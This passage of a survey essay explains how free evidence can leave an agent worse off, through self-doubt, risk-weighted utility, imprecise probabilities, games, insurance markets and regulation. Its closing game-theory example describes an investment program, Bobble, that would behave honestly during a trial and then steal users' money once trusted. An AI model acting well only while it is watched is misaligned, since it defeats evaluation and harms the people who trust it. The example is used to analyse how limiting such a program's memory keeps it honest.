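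Neth argues that Ann can rationally doubt herself in this way, though she may in fact conditionalize every time. Whether she will do so tomorrow is an empirical question, like whether she will have a stroke. If her credence that she might fail were zero, conditionalizing could never raise it, even if she learned she had just taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy. She can also plan to conditionalize and still have doubts, just as a runner can plan to finish a ten-kilometre race and think she might not.

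Neth proves that any doubt about whether one will conditionalize, however slight, makes free information harmful in some possible decision. Suppose Ann's present credence in A given E is r, but she might give A a higher credence, q, after learning E. Consider a bet on A that takes effect only if E is true and breaks even at a credence between r and q. She now thinks she ought to refuse this bet if she learns E, but she might accept it. The proof assumes that her departures from conditionalization are unrelated to which act is actually best, so it doesn't cover clairvoyants, who would depart from the rule by becoming more confident of the truth.

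Ann looks away for much the same reason that someone who knows irrelevant numbers sway her avoids the wheel of fortune. She fears making a mistake, so her reason doesn't apply to an agent who is certain of reasoning perfectly. But rationality doesn't seem to require such certainty. A teacher who suspects she would give too much weight to a student's earlier A can cover the names on a stack of essays without having made any mistake.

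### Which misjudgments do harm

Some ways of misjudging evidence never leave an agent worse off than having no evidence. Suppose she underreacts, so that her new credences always lie between her prior and the correct ones. She will sometimes stick with her original choice when she ought to change it, but then she is no worse off than if she had learned nothing. When she does change, she is right to, because the advantage of one act over another changes linearly with credence. If the new act already looks better partway from the prior to the correct credence, it is better still at the correct one.

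Overreacting to evidence can harm an agent. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, describes an agent who thinks a proposition is 50% likely and may take a gamble that gains 20 if it is true and loses 30 if it is false. She should gamble only if her credence is above 60%. Suppose some evidence should raise her credence to 56.25%, but she raises it to 62.5%. She then takes the gamble, which has an expected value of about −1.9 at the correct credence.

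For an agent who underreacts to evidence, some information is never worse than none, but more information can be worse than less. Suppose she moves only halfway from her prior to the correct credence. One test should leave her at 0 with chance ⅓ or at 75% with chance ⅔. In the second case she moves to 62.5% and rightly takes the gamble, so the test is worth 5 to her. A finer test splits the favourable result into two equally likely ones, which should leave her at 62.5% and 87.5%. After the weaker result she moves only to 56.25% and passes up a gamble she should take, so the finer test is worth only about 4.6.

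Whitmeyer (2023), in *Bayes = Blackwell, Almost*, asks which rules for revising credences never make additional information harmful. He considers rules under which an agent's new credence depends only on what the correct one would be, and he evaluates her choices by the correct credences, as an agent who foresaw her own errors would. If there are three or more possibilities, the rule is continuous, and the agent's new credences vary with what she learns, then conditionalization is the only such rule that never makes additional information harmful.

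With just two possibilities, an agent can also avoid being harmed by information if she caps her confidence, for instance by treating any correct credence above 90% as 90% and any below 10% as 10%, while conditionalizing in between. Extra evidence beyond a cap never changes what she does, so it neither hurts nor helps her. Whitmeyer shows that if we also require any additional information to be strictly beneficial in some decision, conditionalization is again the only rule that qualifies.

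These theorems give an agent a practical reason to conditionalize if she can. They don't help Ann, who already intends to conditionalize but doubts that she will succeed.

### Infinitely many possible observations

Even an agent who conditionalizes perfectly, and is certain that she will, can have a reason to avoid free evidence if there are infinitely many things she might learn. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2008) examines such cases, which depend on a property of probability called countable additivity. This property requires that, if no two propositions on an infinite list can be true together, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Most of probability theory assumes this, but some theorists, notably the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, have required it only for finite lists. Their weaker rule permits a fair lottery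 over all the positive whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero although some number is certain to win.

An example shows how this can make evidence harmful. An experimenter secretly tosses a fair coin and then picks a whole number. If the coin landed heads, she picks 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, and so on. If it landed tails, she draws the number from the fair infinite lottery. Suppose an agent learns that the number is 7. That number had positive probability if the coin landed heads and zero probability if it landed tails, so the agent becomes certain of heads. The same is true of every other number. Before the agent sees the number, her credence in heads is ½, but she already knows that it will be 1 once she sees it.

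Suppose she is offered a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. She would refuse it now, because its expected value is −$0.50, but she would accept it after seeing any number. She should therefore pay up to 50 cents not to look. Unlike in the clock example, the numbers form a partition, but Good's proof still fails because the probabilities of "tails and 1", "tails and 2" and so on add up to zero, while the probability of tails is ½.

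Improper priors cause similar trouble. An improper prior gives weights to infinitely many possibilities, often the same weight to each, so that the total is infinite. Statisticians use such priors to represent ignorance, because updating them on data usually yields ordinary credences. An example adapted from the statistician Mervyn Stone uses a network of roads that extends forever without loops, with four roads meeting at every junction. One junction is home. From any other junction, one road leads towards home and three lead away. A walker starts at an unknown junction, with every junction given equal weight, and takes one of its four roads at random to the next junction. Wherever she started, the chance that she moved away from home is at least ¾.

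The agent now learns where the walker ended up, and thinks the walker is equally likely to have come from each of the four neighbouring junctions. Unless the walker is at home, three of these are farther from home than her current position, so the probability that she moved away drops to ¼. If she is at home, it drops to zero. Suppose the agent can make an even-money $1 bet on either "away" or "towards". Before learning the location, the agent would bet on "away" and expect to gain at least 50 cents. Whatever location she learns, she will switch to "towards", which by her earlier probabilities loses at least 50 cents on average, so she should pay a dollar beforehand not to be told.

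Whether these agents are fully rational depends on whether rationality requires countable additivity and a proper prior. It would be circular to require them on the grounds that a person without them may pay to avoid the truth, because whether a rational person would ever do that is the point in dispute. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld leave open whether a theory of choice must rule out such payments. The only theory they know of that does so is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that is both countably additive and proper. Neth replies that even this theory can require an agent to refuse free evidence if she isn't certain that she will conditionalize. Requiring a single prior also excludes agents who hold a range of probabilities. Their range can widen whatever they learn, an effect that statisticians call dilation.

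## Risk aversion and imprecise probabilities

An agent with a proper prior, clear evidence and no doubts about her own reasoning can still have a reason not to look at the evidence. This can happen if she chooses by a rule other than maximizing expected utility, or if her credences are ranges instead of single numbers. Both approaches have serious defenders, who consider them rational.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

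Many people would rather have $5 for certain than a coin flip for $10. Expected utility theory can explain this only by supposing that the second $5 matters less to them than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone may value every dollar equally and still prefer the certain $5, because they give extra weight to the worse outcome. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds to credences and utilities a function r, which turns the probability of doing better into the weight the agent gives to doing better. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

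Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain how the rule works. The agent lists the possible outcomes of an act from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst. She then adds each improvement over the outcome before it, weighted by r of the probability that she will get at least that much:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the lowest utility, u₂ the next lowest, and pᵢ the probability of getting uᵢ or more. If r(p) = p, the sum is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent treats a chance of ½ as if it were ¼, so the coin flip for $10 is worth only $2.50 to her.

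Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² can have a sure $50 or a bet that pays $100 if X is true and nothing otherwise. Her credence in X is 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25 to her, and she takes the $50. Now someone offers her a free test first. She thinks a positive and a negative result are equally likely, and they will move her credence in X to 0.8 and 0.2. After a negative result the bet is worth 0.04 × $100 = $4, so she will take the $50. After a positive result it is worth 0.64 × $100 = $64, so she will bet. She can foresee all this, so she knows what taking the test amounts to:

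| Outcome | How it comes about | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Positive result, X false | 0.1 |
| $50 | Negative result | 0.5 |
| $100 | Positive result, X true | 0.4 |

Her chance of getting at least $50 is 0.9, and her chance of getting $100 is 0.4. The prospect is therefore worth 0.81 × $50 + 0.16 × $50 = $48.50 to her. Without the test she gets $50, so she should pay up to $1.50 to avoid it. An agent who maximized expected utility would value the same prospect at $65 and want the test.

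The agent values the same gamble less before she sees the result than after. Betting after a positive result means risking $50 to gain another $50. Once the result is in, the gain has a probability of 0.8 and gets a weight of 0.64. Beforehand, it has a probability of only 0.4 and a weight of 0.16, which makes it worth $8. The 0.1 chance of ending up with nothing costs her (1 − 0.81) × $50 = $9.50, more than the gain is worth. Good's proof calculates what an act contributes under each observation separately, then adds up the contributions. This agent can't do that, because the weight she gives to an outcome depends on the other possible outcomes.

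The test harms her only if it is right between about 71% and 82% of the time, which is accurate enough to change her choice but not to make up for the risk. If it were right 70% of the time, the bet would be worth $49 after a positive result, so she would take the $50 anyway and the test would make no difference. If it were right 90% of the time, taking the test would be worth $55.25, and she would want to take it. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence, which leads someone to a worse choice than she would have made without it. Anyone who gathers evidence runs this risk. For an agent who maximizes expected utility, the chance of being led to a better choice always makes up for it, but for a risk-avoiding agent it may not.

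### Every departure has a price

Buchak's theory is one of several meant to make sense of a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In Campbell-Moore and Salow's version, an agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets and faces two separate choices, between L1 and L2 and between L3 and L4.

| Her ticket | L1 pays | L2 pays | L3 pays | L4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
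| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3 because neither is safe and L4 might pay more. These preferences cannot both maximize expected utility, whatever utilities the sums of money have. The choice between L1 and L2 differs from the choice between L3 and L4 only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option.

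The agent with r(p) = p² has both preferences. She values L1 at $1,000 and L2 at $990.10, but L3 at $12.10 and L4 at $20. Suppose that before choosing between L1 and L2, she could find out whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, L2 now gives her a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which is worth about $1,653 to her, so she will choose it. If it isn't, the choice makes no difference. Finding out is therefore equivalent to taking L2, and she should pay up to $9.90 not to know.

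Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that anyone who violates a condition called independence will sometimes refuse information. Independence requires that an agent who prefers lottery B to lottery A also prefer "B if a coin lands heads, C if tails" to "A if heads, C if tails", whatever C is and whatever the odds of the coin. Suppose an agent prefers B to A but prefers the mixture with A to the mixture with B. Someone offers to tell her how the coin landed before she chooses. If she listens, she will choose B after heads and get C after tails, which amounts to the mixture with B. If she doesn't listen, she can choose the mixture with A, which she prefers, so she declines the offer.

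Wakker assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that her preferences are transitive and continuous, meaning roughly that a small enough change in the odds never reverses them. Given these assumptions, an agent satisfies independence exactly when she maximizes expected utility. So only someone who maximizes expected utility will never turn down free information. Wakker hopes this will count in favour of expected utility, because he thinks information should always be welcome under a good theory of choice. Someone who finds the Allais preferences reasonable can instead conclude that reasonable people sometimes decline free information. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains against two critics, Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, that agents who follow her rule are rational.

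Buchak had also suggested a way to soften the conclusion. A risk-avoiding agent may be practically rational in refusing evidence, but perhaps she still fails as an inquirer, whose aim is accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this won't work if an inquirer may also be averse to risk. They score a credence by its distance from the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The scoring method has to suit the agent's attitude to risk, because otherwise she would expect some other credence to score better than her own.

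For r(p) = p², one suitable penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth divided by the larger of the credence and 1 minus the credence. Suppose a risk-averse inquirer has credence 0.65 in X, and a test will move it to 0.7 or 0.6 with equal probability. Her risk-weighted penalty is 0.455 if she avoids the test and 0.470 if she takes it, so she should avoid it even if she cares only about accuracy. A risk-neutral inquirer who uses the plain squared distance would expect the test to reduce her penalty slightly, from 0.2275 to 0.225.

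Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that such cases exist for every smooth r that always gives improvements less weight than their probability. Their argument assumes that inquirers should weigh accuracy by their own attitude to risk, which someone could reject while accepting Buchak's theory of practical choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to give up on risk avoidance or to accept that an inquirer may sometimes do well to avoid evidence.

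### When learning widens a range of probabilities

Wakker's theorem doesn't cover agents who can't compare every pair of options. Many philosophers and statisticians think a rational agent may be in this position because her evidence doesn't support a single probability. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, gives the example of a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next World Cup. He would pay at most €10 for it and, if he owned it, would sell it for no less than €90. At prices in between, he would neither buy nor sell. A natural way to represent this attitude is a set of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. When he learns something, he conditionalizes each probability in the set.

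With such a set, learning something can make a credence less precise. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin, and consider the proposition that either Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany doesn't win and it lands tails. Whatever Germany's chances are, this proposition has a probability of exactly ½, because the coin is equally likely to match Germany's result or not. But once Wheeler learns that the coin landed heads, the proposition is true only if Germany wins, so its probability is now anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the coin lands tails, it is true only if Germany doesn't win, and the range is the same. So he knows before the toss that learning the result will make his credence less precise, whatever the result is, an effect called dilation.

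Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* how dilation can give someone a reason to avoid evidence. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to pick an urn and then draw a marble from it at random. A bet on black wins $3 if the marble is black and loses $1 if it is white. If X holds k black marbles, Y holds 10 − k, so the probability of black is ½ × k/10 + ½ × (10 − k)/10 = ½, whatever k is. The bet therefore has an expected value of exactly $1, and she should take it.

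Before she decides, she can find out which urn the coin picked. If it picked X, the probability of black is k/10, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth between −$1 and $3. The same is true if it picked Y. Her choice then depends on her rule for deciding with a range of probabilities. Gamma-maximin, a well-known cautious rule, is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. By this rule she will decline the bet, since its lowest value is −$1 and declining is worth $0. She therefore loses a bet worth $1 by finding out which urn it is, and she should pay up to $1 not to know.

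People who choose cautiously in this way need not be confused about probability. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, which Pettigrew discusses, one ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose odds they know, as gamma-maximin also recommends. Pettigrew shows that in one of the two choices, anyone with these preferences will want to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. For a gamma-maximin agent, this is the second choice. If she learned that the ball wasn't yellow, she would switch to red, because its probability would then be at least ⅓ while black's might be zero. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. So learning would in effect replace her bet on "black or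 yellow", which has a probability of ⅔, with one on "red or yellow", whose probability might be only ⅓.

### Permitting ignorance without requiring it

Bradley and Steele describe a conflict between three claims that each look plausible: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, it is not irrational to have imprecise credences, and every plausible rule for choosing with imprecise credences sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. They keep the second and third claims and weaken the first to say that a theory of choice may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but should never require it.

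They defend this position with a more permissive rule than gamma-maximin. An option is unacceptable only if some other option has a higher expected utility by every probability in the agent's set. They compare the set to a committee in which each member has one precise probability. One member, Mrs. Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, so she thinks the bet is worth $3 if the urn is X and −$1 if it is Y. Other members disagree, and Mr. White is sure that all the black marbles are in Y. Once the committee knows which urn it is, the permissive rule therefore allows it either to bet or to decline. Mrs. Black can't tell in advance which it will do, so she has to consider four possibilities:

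| What the committee does after learning | Value according to Mrs. Black |
|---|---|
| Bets only if the urn is X | $1.50 |
| Bets either way | $1 |
| Never bets | $0 |
| Bets only if the urn is Y | −$0.50 |

Not learning is worth $1 to her. Some of these possibilities are better than that and some are worse, so she can't say that either learning or not learning is better. The committee may do either.

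The argument works for any decision of this kind. By Good's theorem, each member thinks that learning would be at least as good as not learning if she alone made the later choice. The permissive rule always allows the committee to choose the act she would then choose. So she thinks that at least one way the committee might choose after learning is at least as good as not learning. No member can therefore say that learning is certain to be worse, and the rule never forbids it.

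This is a weaker guarantee than Good's. The permissive rule doesn't require the agent to look, and it lets her pay not to. Mrs. Black thinks learning could be worth as little as −$0.50, so the rule allows her to pay up to $1.50 to avoid it. Under gamma-maximin, she would have paid at most $1, which is all the bet is worth.

Bradley and Steele nevertheless think that no rule for imprecise credences can do better. An agent who departs from expected utility must give up either independence or the requirement that she can compare every pair of options. Giving up independence in a way that reverses a preference will sometimes require her to refuse information, as Wakker's argument shows, whereas giving up the comparison requirement at worst permits her to refuse it.

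### Three ways to plan ahead

All these arguments assume that the agent predicts her later choice and treats it as a fact she can't change. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice and contrast it with naive and resolute choice. A naive chooser picks the plan that now looks best, without asking whether she will carry it out. A resolute chooser also picks the plan that now looks best, but then keeps to it, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice.

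Bradley and Steele illustrate sophisticated choice with Odysseus, who would most like to stay untied, hear the Sirens' song and remain on his ship. He knows the song would make him jump overboard, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. A naive Odysseus would stay untied and drown.

The differences also show up in the choice between $50 and the bet on X. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² will receive an extra $1 for taking the test. The plan she ranks highest is to take the test and then take the $50 whatever the result, for a total of $51.

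| | What she does | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the test, planning to take the $50, but bets if the result is positive | $49.50 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses the test and the extra dollar, and takes the $50 | $50 |
| Resolute | Takes the test and the extra dollar, and takes the $50 whatever the result | $51 |

Without the extra dollar, the test is worth −$1.50 to the sophisticated chooser and nothing to the resolute one, who can look and still take the sure $50. But the resolute chooser can still act on some tests. If the test were right 90% of the time, her best plan would be to bet if the result was positive, and she would gain $5.25 by looking.

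The same goes for the marbles, where the plan "bet, whichever urn it is" has an expected value of exactly $1 under every probability in the agent's set. A resolute agent can therefore learn which urn the coin toss selected and still bet, even though learning this widens her credence in black to the whole range from 0 to 1.

Campbell-Moore and Salow remark in a note that resolute choice restores the rule against refusing free evidence, but "somewhat trivially". The argument that "you can always ignore it" is sound for a resolute agent because she will keep to the policy she ranks best.

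Iskandar's *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (July 2026) proves a precise version of this for agents who rank policies by their lowest expected utility. The value of any information is at least zero if all the constant policies are available, but can be negative if they are not. Iskandar presents this as a form of known results suited to research planning, not as a new general theorem.

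His example of a negative value amounts to this. An agent can see one of two fair coins. She knows that the coins either always match or always differ, but has no idea which. She may bet $1 at even odds that they match.

| Policy | Value if the coins always match | Value if they always differ | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always bet | $1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet only on seeing heads | $0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
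| Bet only on seeing tails | $0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

Without looking, she would decline the bet and get $0. If she looks and can follow any of the four policies, she can still get $0, so looking costs her nothing. But if she must base her choice on what she sees, only the last two policies remain, and the value of looking is −$0.50.

Iskandar's guarantee depends on what it means for a policy to be available. He links his theorem to Bradley and Steele's example and says that information can be bad for an agent who cannot fall back on a policy of ignoring it. He adds that the guarantee holds for people who plan research, because they are always free not to act on inconclusive results. But the gamma-maximin agent with the marbles does follow a constant policy after learning which urn it is, since she declines the bet in either case, and it is the wrong policy. "Always bet" would have been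 worth $1, and nobody prevents her from betting, but after learning either result she won't want to. So the guarantee holds only for an agent who will carry out the policy she ranks highest in advance.

Wakker considered and rejected this solution. He grants that an agent who violates independence might like to settle her later choice in advance, but says she can't, because she will choose whatever she prefers when the time comes and can foresee this. That is true of Odysseus, who loses control of himself when he hears the song, but less clearly true of the agent with the positive test result, who is calm, remembers her plan and could take the $50. McClennen thinks she can keep to her plan and that doing so may be rational, though others doubt that it is rational to pass up an option she now prefers. Updateless decision theory also tells agents to follow the policy that was best in advance,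 and applies this rule to agents who maximize expected utility with a single precise prior.

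## Other people who react to what you know

Free information can leave an agent worse off if other people change what they do because she has it, even if she maximizes expected utility with precise credences, sees the evidence clearly and is certain that she will reason well. Good's proof excludes this with its fifth condition, that the state of the world doesn't depend on whether she looks. That condition often fails when the state includes the choices of someone who knows whether she has looked. Game theory, which studies choices whose outcomes depend on what several people do, offers many examples.

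### Osborne's game

Wheeler describes a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne. Player 1 chooses T or B, and at the same time Player 2 chooses L, M or R. Their utilities also depend on which of two equally likely states is true. In each cell, the first number is Player 1's utility and the second is Player 2's.

| State 1 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

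| State 2 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The states differ only in that the payoffs for M and R are swapped. Osborne writes 2ε and 3ε where these tables have 0.2 and 0.3, and ε can be any number between 0 and ½.

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If Player 1 chooses B, M and R are each worth 1.5 on average to Player 2, while L is worth 2. If he chooses T, M and R are each worth 0.15, and L is worth 0.2. So L is best for her whatever he does. He can work this out, and against L he gets 2 from B and only 1 from T, so he chooses B and each player gets 2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could do better by changing only their own.

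Suppose that Player 2 will learn the state before she chooses. Player 1 won't learn it, but he knows that she will. In state 1, R is best for her whatever he does, since it gives her 3 instead of 2 if he chooses B, and 0.3 instead of 0.2 if he chooses T. In state 2, the same is true of M. So Player 1 knows that she won't choose L. B gives him nothing unless she chooses L, so he chooses T. He gets 1 and she gets 0.3. She gets 1.7 less than she would have without learning the state, and she should have been willing to pay up to that much to remain uninformed. For other values of ε she gets 3ε, which is always less than 1.5.

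She can't avoid the loss by ignoring what she has learned. If she chose L anyway, she would get 0.2, because Player 1 has already chosen T. Osborne thought information could harm someone only in games, but Wheeler points to dilation as a counterexample.

### Knowing, and being thought to know

Two things changed between the two versions of the game. Player 2 learned the state, and Player 1 came to believe that she would. We can separate them by working out what she gets if his belief is mistaken:

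| | He thinks she doesn't know the state | He thinks she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know it | 2 | 0.2 |
| She knows it | 3 | 0.3 |

Whatever he believes, she does better if she knows the state. Whatever she knows, she does worse if he thinks she knows it.

Neyman (1991) makes a general argument of this kind in *The Positive Value of Information*. He argues that we should place the situations with and without the extra information inside one larger game. The usual claim that information can hurt a player rests on comparing the equilibria of two different games, which he considers the wrong comparison. He proves that in the larger game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same can't be worse off in equilibrium.

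Suppose that in Osborne's game, Player 2 learns the state with probability q, and Player 1 knows q but not whether she has learned it. If q is below ½, he expects her to choose L more than half the time, so he chooses B. She then gets 3 if she knows the state and 2 if she doesn't. If q is above ½, he chooses T, and her payoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.2. In both cases, she does better if she knows the state. But if q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, she is much worse off whether or not she knows it. By Neyman's theorem, she has a reason to look if looking won't change anyone's opinion about what she knows, but the theorem gives her no reason to want a higher q.

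Other results cover information that everyone knows about. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, consider games in which one achievable combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. They prove that these payoffs can arise in equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. A team that divides its winnings equally meets this condition, as does a person deciding alone, so Blackwell's ranking of observations is a special case. Osborne's game doesn't meet it, because Player 2 can get 3 only when Player 1 gets nothing.

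Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any range of possible payoffs (formally, a convex polyhedron) that contains no combination best for everyone, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. But in a two-person game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, extra information never hurts the player who gets it, since it can't lower the payoff she can guarantee herself. Osborne's players can both lose because their interests partly coincide, and both prefer B and L to what they get once one of them is informed.

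### News that arrives before the insurance

Information can also do harm when everyone receives it. Suppose two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, with equal chances. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with, so the first 50 sacks matter more to him than the next 50. If they agree now to split the harvest, each is sure to get 50 sacks, for a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

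Now suppose that, before the farmers can agree to share, someone announces who will have the harvest. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share, so there is no agreement. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, the same as the utility of a certain 25 sacks. Each of them should therefore be willing to give up as many as 25 of his 50 sacks to prevent the announcement.

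This is a simple case of what economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, observed that people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded, because nobody will insure those who are known to be unlucky. But if the farmers have already signed a contract, the announcement does no harm, because the contract obliges the lucky one to share.

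In the farmers' case, secret knowledge also helps the farmer who has it, but only if the other farmer doesn't know she has it. Suppose one farmer secretly learns the outcome in advance. If she is going to have the harvest, she refuses to sign and keeps a utility of 10. If she isn't, she signs and gets 7.07. Her average is about 8.54, while the other farmer's falls to about 3.54. But if he knows that she knows, he will realize that she will agree to share only when the harvest is his. He will refuse, and both will average 5, just as they would after a public announcement. Similarly, Wheeler points out that one way to repair the market for used cars would be to make the dealers as ignorant as the buyers.

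Hirshleifer was mainly interested in how much more a secret can be worth to one person than to everyone together. In his example, people trade claims to next year's corn before they know which of two states will occur. Each person will receive 200 units in state a and 80 in state b. A claim to one unit in state a costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in state b costs 0.5. Someone who secretly learns that state a will occur can sell her 80 state-b claims, which she knows are worthless, for 40 units of present corn and buy 133 more units for state a, at the others' expense. If everyone learns it at once, nobody will buy the state-b claims. Since these people are all alike, each ends up with exactly what he would have had anyway, so the information is worth nothing to the community.

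In that example the public news is merely useless. Such news does harm when people start with different prospects, as the two farmers do, and would have traded to reduce their risks. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, shows that better information makes everyone worse off in an exchange economy where people share risks in competitive markets, provided their total demand matches that of one imaginary agent who owns everything. This agent is indifferent to the information, so an economist who judged the policy by its effect on her would miss the harm to the real people.

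Real farmers can also use a forecast to decide what to plant. Hirshleifer grants that public information is useful in this way when there is production, and that this benefit must be weighed against the added risk. *The Two Faces of Information*, a 2021 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models both effects. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder to share the risk of those shocks. The paper identifies conditions under which the second effect is larger, so that society is better off without information that is free and precise.

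### Ignorance as a bargaining position

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that ignorance can be a strength in a negotiation. One of his examples, quoted in the LessWrong post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, is a business that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency. The agency speaks to the debtors, but the debtors can't reach the business with pleas or threats. A debtor who understands the arrangement has no reason to threaten the business, because it would never hear the threat.

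Refusing to watch can have the same effect. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. A visible blindfold can therefore help a driver in the game of chicken, because his opponent has no reason to disable her own steering if she knows he won't see her do it.

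Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested Schelling's idea in an experiment. A proposer chose one of two offers, which a responder could accept or reject. The first offer always paid the proposer more. In one state of the world it was also better for the responder, and in the other it was worse. The responder always knew the state. Conrads and Irlenbusch report that the results confirmed Schelling's conjecture, so a proposer could gain from not knowing the state.

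This is weaker evidence about ideally rational players than it may seem. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer that paid more than rejecting it, whatever the proposer knew. A more likely explanation is that people resent an unfair offer more when the proposer knows it is unfair. A proposer who expects this resentment still has a sound reason to stay ignorant, as long as the responder knows that the proposer is ignorant.

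### The inspection a manager would pay to avoid

People may also avoid information because of what a regulator will do about it. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, describe a manager responsible for a structure that might fail, such as a bridge. A regulation requires her to repair it if the probability of failure is above a threshold. She would accept a higher risk than the regulation allows, because others would bear some of the costs of a failure.

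Suppose repairs cost $500,000 and a failure would cost the manager $1 million. Without the regulation, she would repair the structure only if failure were more than 50% likely. The regulation sets the threshold at 20%. She now thinks failure is 15% likely, so the regulation lets her do nothing, at an expected cost of $150,000. She could have a free inspection, which is equally likely to lower the probability to zero or raise it to 30%. If it rises to 30%, she would have to spend $500,000 to remove an expected loss of only $300,000. Her expected cost with the inspection is therefore ½ × $500,000 + ½ × $0 = $250,000, and she should pay up to $100,000 to avoid the inspection.

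| | Expected cost without inspection | Expected cost with inspection | Value of inspection to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Regulation | $150,000 | $250,000 | −$100,000 |
| No regulation, but she pays the full cost of a failure | $375,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 |

In the last row, a failure costs society $2.5 million in total, the figure that would justify a 20% threshold. If a penalty makes the manager bear all of that cost, she will repair the structure at the same point as the regulator would, so the regulation becomes unnecessary, and she will also want the inspection. Pozzi and colleagues recommend such penalties and incentives because a regulator who controls only repairs may discourage the manager from finding out whether they are needed. The regulator could also pay for inspections or require them.

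In Pozzi and colleagues' example, the manager would pay up to 14% of the cost of repairs to avoid an inspection. She may pay even more to avoid one that provides almost no information. If her credence is just below the threshold, the slightest bad news will force her to make repairs, so she would pay up to 35% of their cost to avoid the inspection. If her credence is just above the threshold, she would pay the same amount to get an equally uninformative inspection, in the hope that slightly good news will spare her the repairs.

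Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, extend the analysis to a manager who makes such decisions repeatedly as a structure ages. They assume that she has to share everything she learns with the regulator. Without that assumption, she could have the structure inspected in secret and ignore a bad result. But she would then be knowingly endangering other people, and Pozzi and colleagues note that the law usually punishes such recklessness more severely than negligence. She therefore still has a reason to avoid the inspection if her secret might come out.

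### Players who forget

Forgetting may help a player if gaining information can hurt her. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) compares what a forgetful player gets with what she would get if she remembered everything she had once known. In the paper's main example, Alice is deciding whether to trust her money to an investment program called Bobble, which first goes through a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice leaves with small compensation. If it behaves honestly, it gains access to her money and can then either invest it for her or steal it.

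Suppose Bobble gets $8 for running off with the money and $5 for investing it honestly. If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, it has to follow the same policy in both stages. Cheating would get it caught in the trial, and cheating at random some of the time can't earn it more than $5, so it does best to be honest throughout. Alice can work this out, so she trusts Bobble and both of them gain. If Bobble can remember, its best plan is to behave during the trial and steal afterwards. Alice can work this out too, so she walks away and neither gains. Berker and colleagues prove that for any fraction, however small, there is a two-player game in which giving one player a perfect memory reduces both players' payoffs to that fraction or less of what they were.

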